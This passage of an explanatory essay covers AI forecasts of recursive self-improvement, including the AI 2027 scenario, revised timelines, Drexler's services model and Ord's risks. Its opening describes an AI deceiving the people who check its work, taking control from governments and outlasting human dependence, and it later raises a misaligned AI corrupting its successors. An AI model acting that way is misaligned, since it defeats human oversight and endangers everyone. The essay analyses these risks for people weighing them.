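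The first of these steps takes only skill at AI research and enough skill at deception to get past the people checking the work. The later steps take engineering, biology and enough competence at ordinary work for governments to rely on the AI. Competition between the United States and China gives each country a reason to hand over control, so the AI doesn't need to win over a hostile public. It can also wait until its robots no longer depend on people, so it doesn't need brilliant timing. The AI in this story therefore needs a broad range of abilities, but it doesn't have to be better than people at everything.

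The catastrophe doesn't have to include extinction either, because people who survived would still have lost control of their future. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources.

### How the forecast has changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting method with the *AI Futures Model*, which follows two skills, coding and *research taste* (choosing good experiments and learning the right lessons from them). It puts more weight on taste, because faster coding helps little once a company runs short of computing power for experiments. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would not cause an explosion, since each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. But the doublings got faster in 38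 per cent of simulations.

The new model also has a milestone for breadth, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. More precisely, this AI could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Three months could be long enough to train it in any skills it lacked, so it would not have to be good at all these jobs from the start. The AI Futures Project calls the model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

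Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. In AI 2027, it takes nine months.

The expected dates first moved later and then earlier. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), although Lifland's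 was still January 2030.

Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution to this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a contribution by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

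These revisions rest mainly on evidence about coding and the pace of AI research. We can use it to judge when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive, but not whether half a jump is enough to extend its ability from research to everything else.

### Many services instead of one machine

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI research could be automated but does not think it has to produce an all-round machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which one system might propose network designs, another prepare training data and a third test the results. Together they would produce better tools for AI research, so AI would improve recursively without any single system redesigning itself.

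The same research services can produce a medical system, a translation system and a system for designing bridges. Each does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, such services could do everything people want from superintelligence, including creating new services as needed. But the bridge-design system can't negotiate, and none of the services has to pursue its own goals over many years.

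This picture includes self-amplification but no single machine that is better in every way. Its systems are what Chalmers calls offshoots. The dangers of misuse remain, since a criminal could ask for a hacking service, but there is no AI like the one at the center of the AI 2027 story.

Critics doubt that Drexler's picture would be stable. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outperform systems that only answer questions. An agent can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, so it should learn faster. It also doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so companies that use agents should beat companies that don't. Drexler can reply that an agent may do all this within a bounded task, but some jobs, such as running a company or fighting a war, are hard to divide into bounded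 tasks.

Language models are mixed evidence for Drexler's expectation of many specialists. Their breadth counts against it, but companies now use them in teams, with different copies planning, coding and checking, and give them specialist tools. Such a team is organised like Drexler's services, although every member may be a copy of the same general model.

A more serious objection is that someone could build the all-round agent anyway. If services can create any new service on request, they can help create an agent with broad abilities and long-term goals. Drexler accepts that this is possible but expects that people could by then use other highly capable services to detect and restrain the agent. That defence is plausible if the strongest services are widely available, but much weaker if one developer is far ahead.

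### An explosion confined to AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60 per cent chance in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Such a system might have little skill at persuasion or strategy.

Machines that could only design one another would be fairly harmless. The danger comes from what people, or the machines, could do with so much design ability. Ord lists four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and all four could apply before any machine was better than people at everything.

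The first is lack of time. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, a company's deliberations, or society's ability to respond. If AI improved at ten times its old pace, it would make twenty years' worth of progress during the two years it took to pass a law. Automated researchers could also speed up some safety research, particularly where a computer can score the results, but they could not make a parliament deliberate ten times as fast.

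Capabilities could also rise much further between one release and the next. Society would then have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before facing very powerful ones. A narrow explosion could have this effect if a company used its automated researchers to add a new ability, such as designing viruses, all at once.

Another danger is that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system after it. This needs the least breadth, because the AI would be doing the work it was built for. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which is two milestones before superintelligence, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would put people in an extremely bad position. Honest mistakes could spread in the same way if a designer wrongly believed that a change to the training had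 made its successor safer.

Finally, the leading developer's advantage would grow. If progress became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be behind by what used to be five years of progress. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The leader would benefit even without an all-round machine, because whichever specialist it chose to build would be years' worth of progress ahead of anyone else's. Drexler's defence would therefore fail just when people needed it.

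Ord suggests these risks might justify limiting how much AI capabilities can rise each month, or requiring pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels. Both measures could apply to AI research before anyone knew how broad the resulting systems' abilities would be.

### A threshold for pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, whether observed or only expected. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in an updated securities filing from early November 2026 that it might soon reach this threshold. The company warned that its models could advance faster than it could develop and test safeguards, and admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations immediately.

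In a further filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, not the range of things a model can do. That makes sense for guarding against the dangers on Ord's list, most of which depend on pace. But it would be a poor way to detect a system that could run a government or design a pathogen, because that requires testing for those abilities.

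Anthropic is still pursuing recursive self-improvement after meeting the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. UA.News reports that Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and create its successors without meaningful human oversight, and is considering a policy change to keep people in control of the process.
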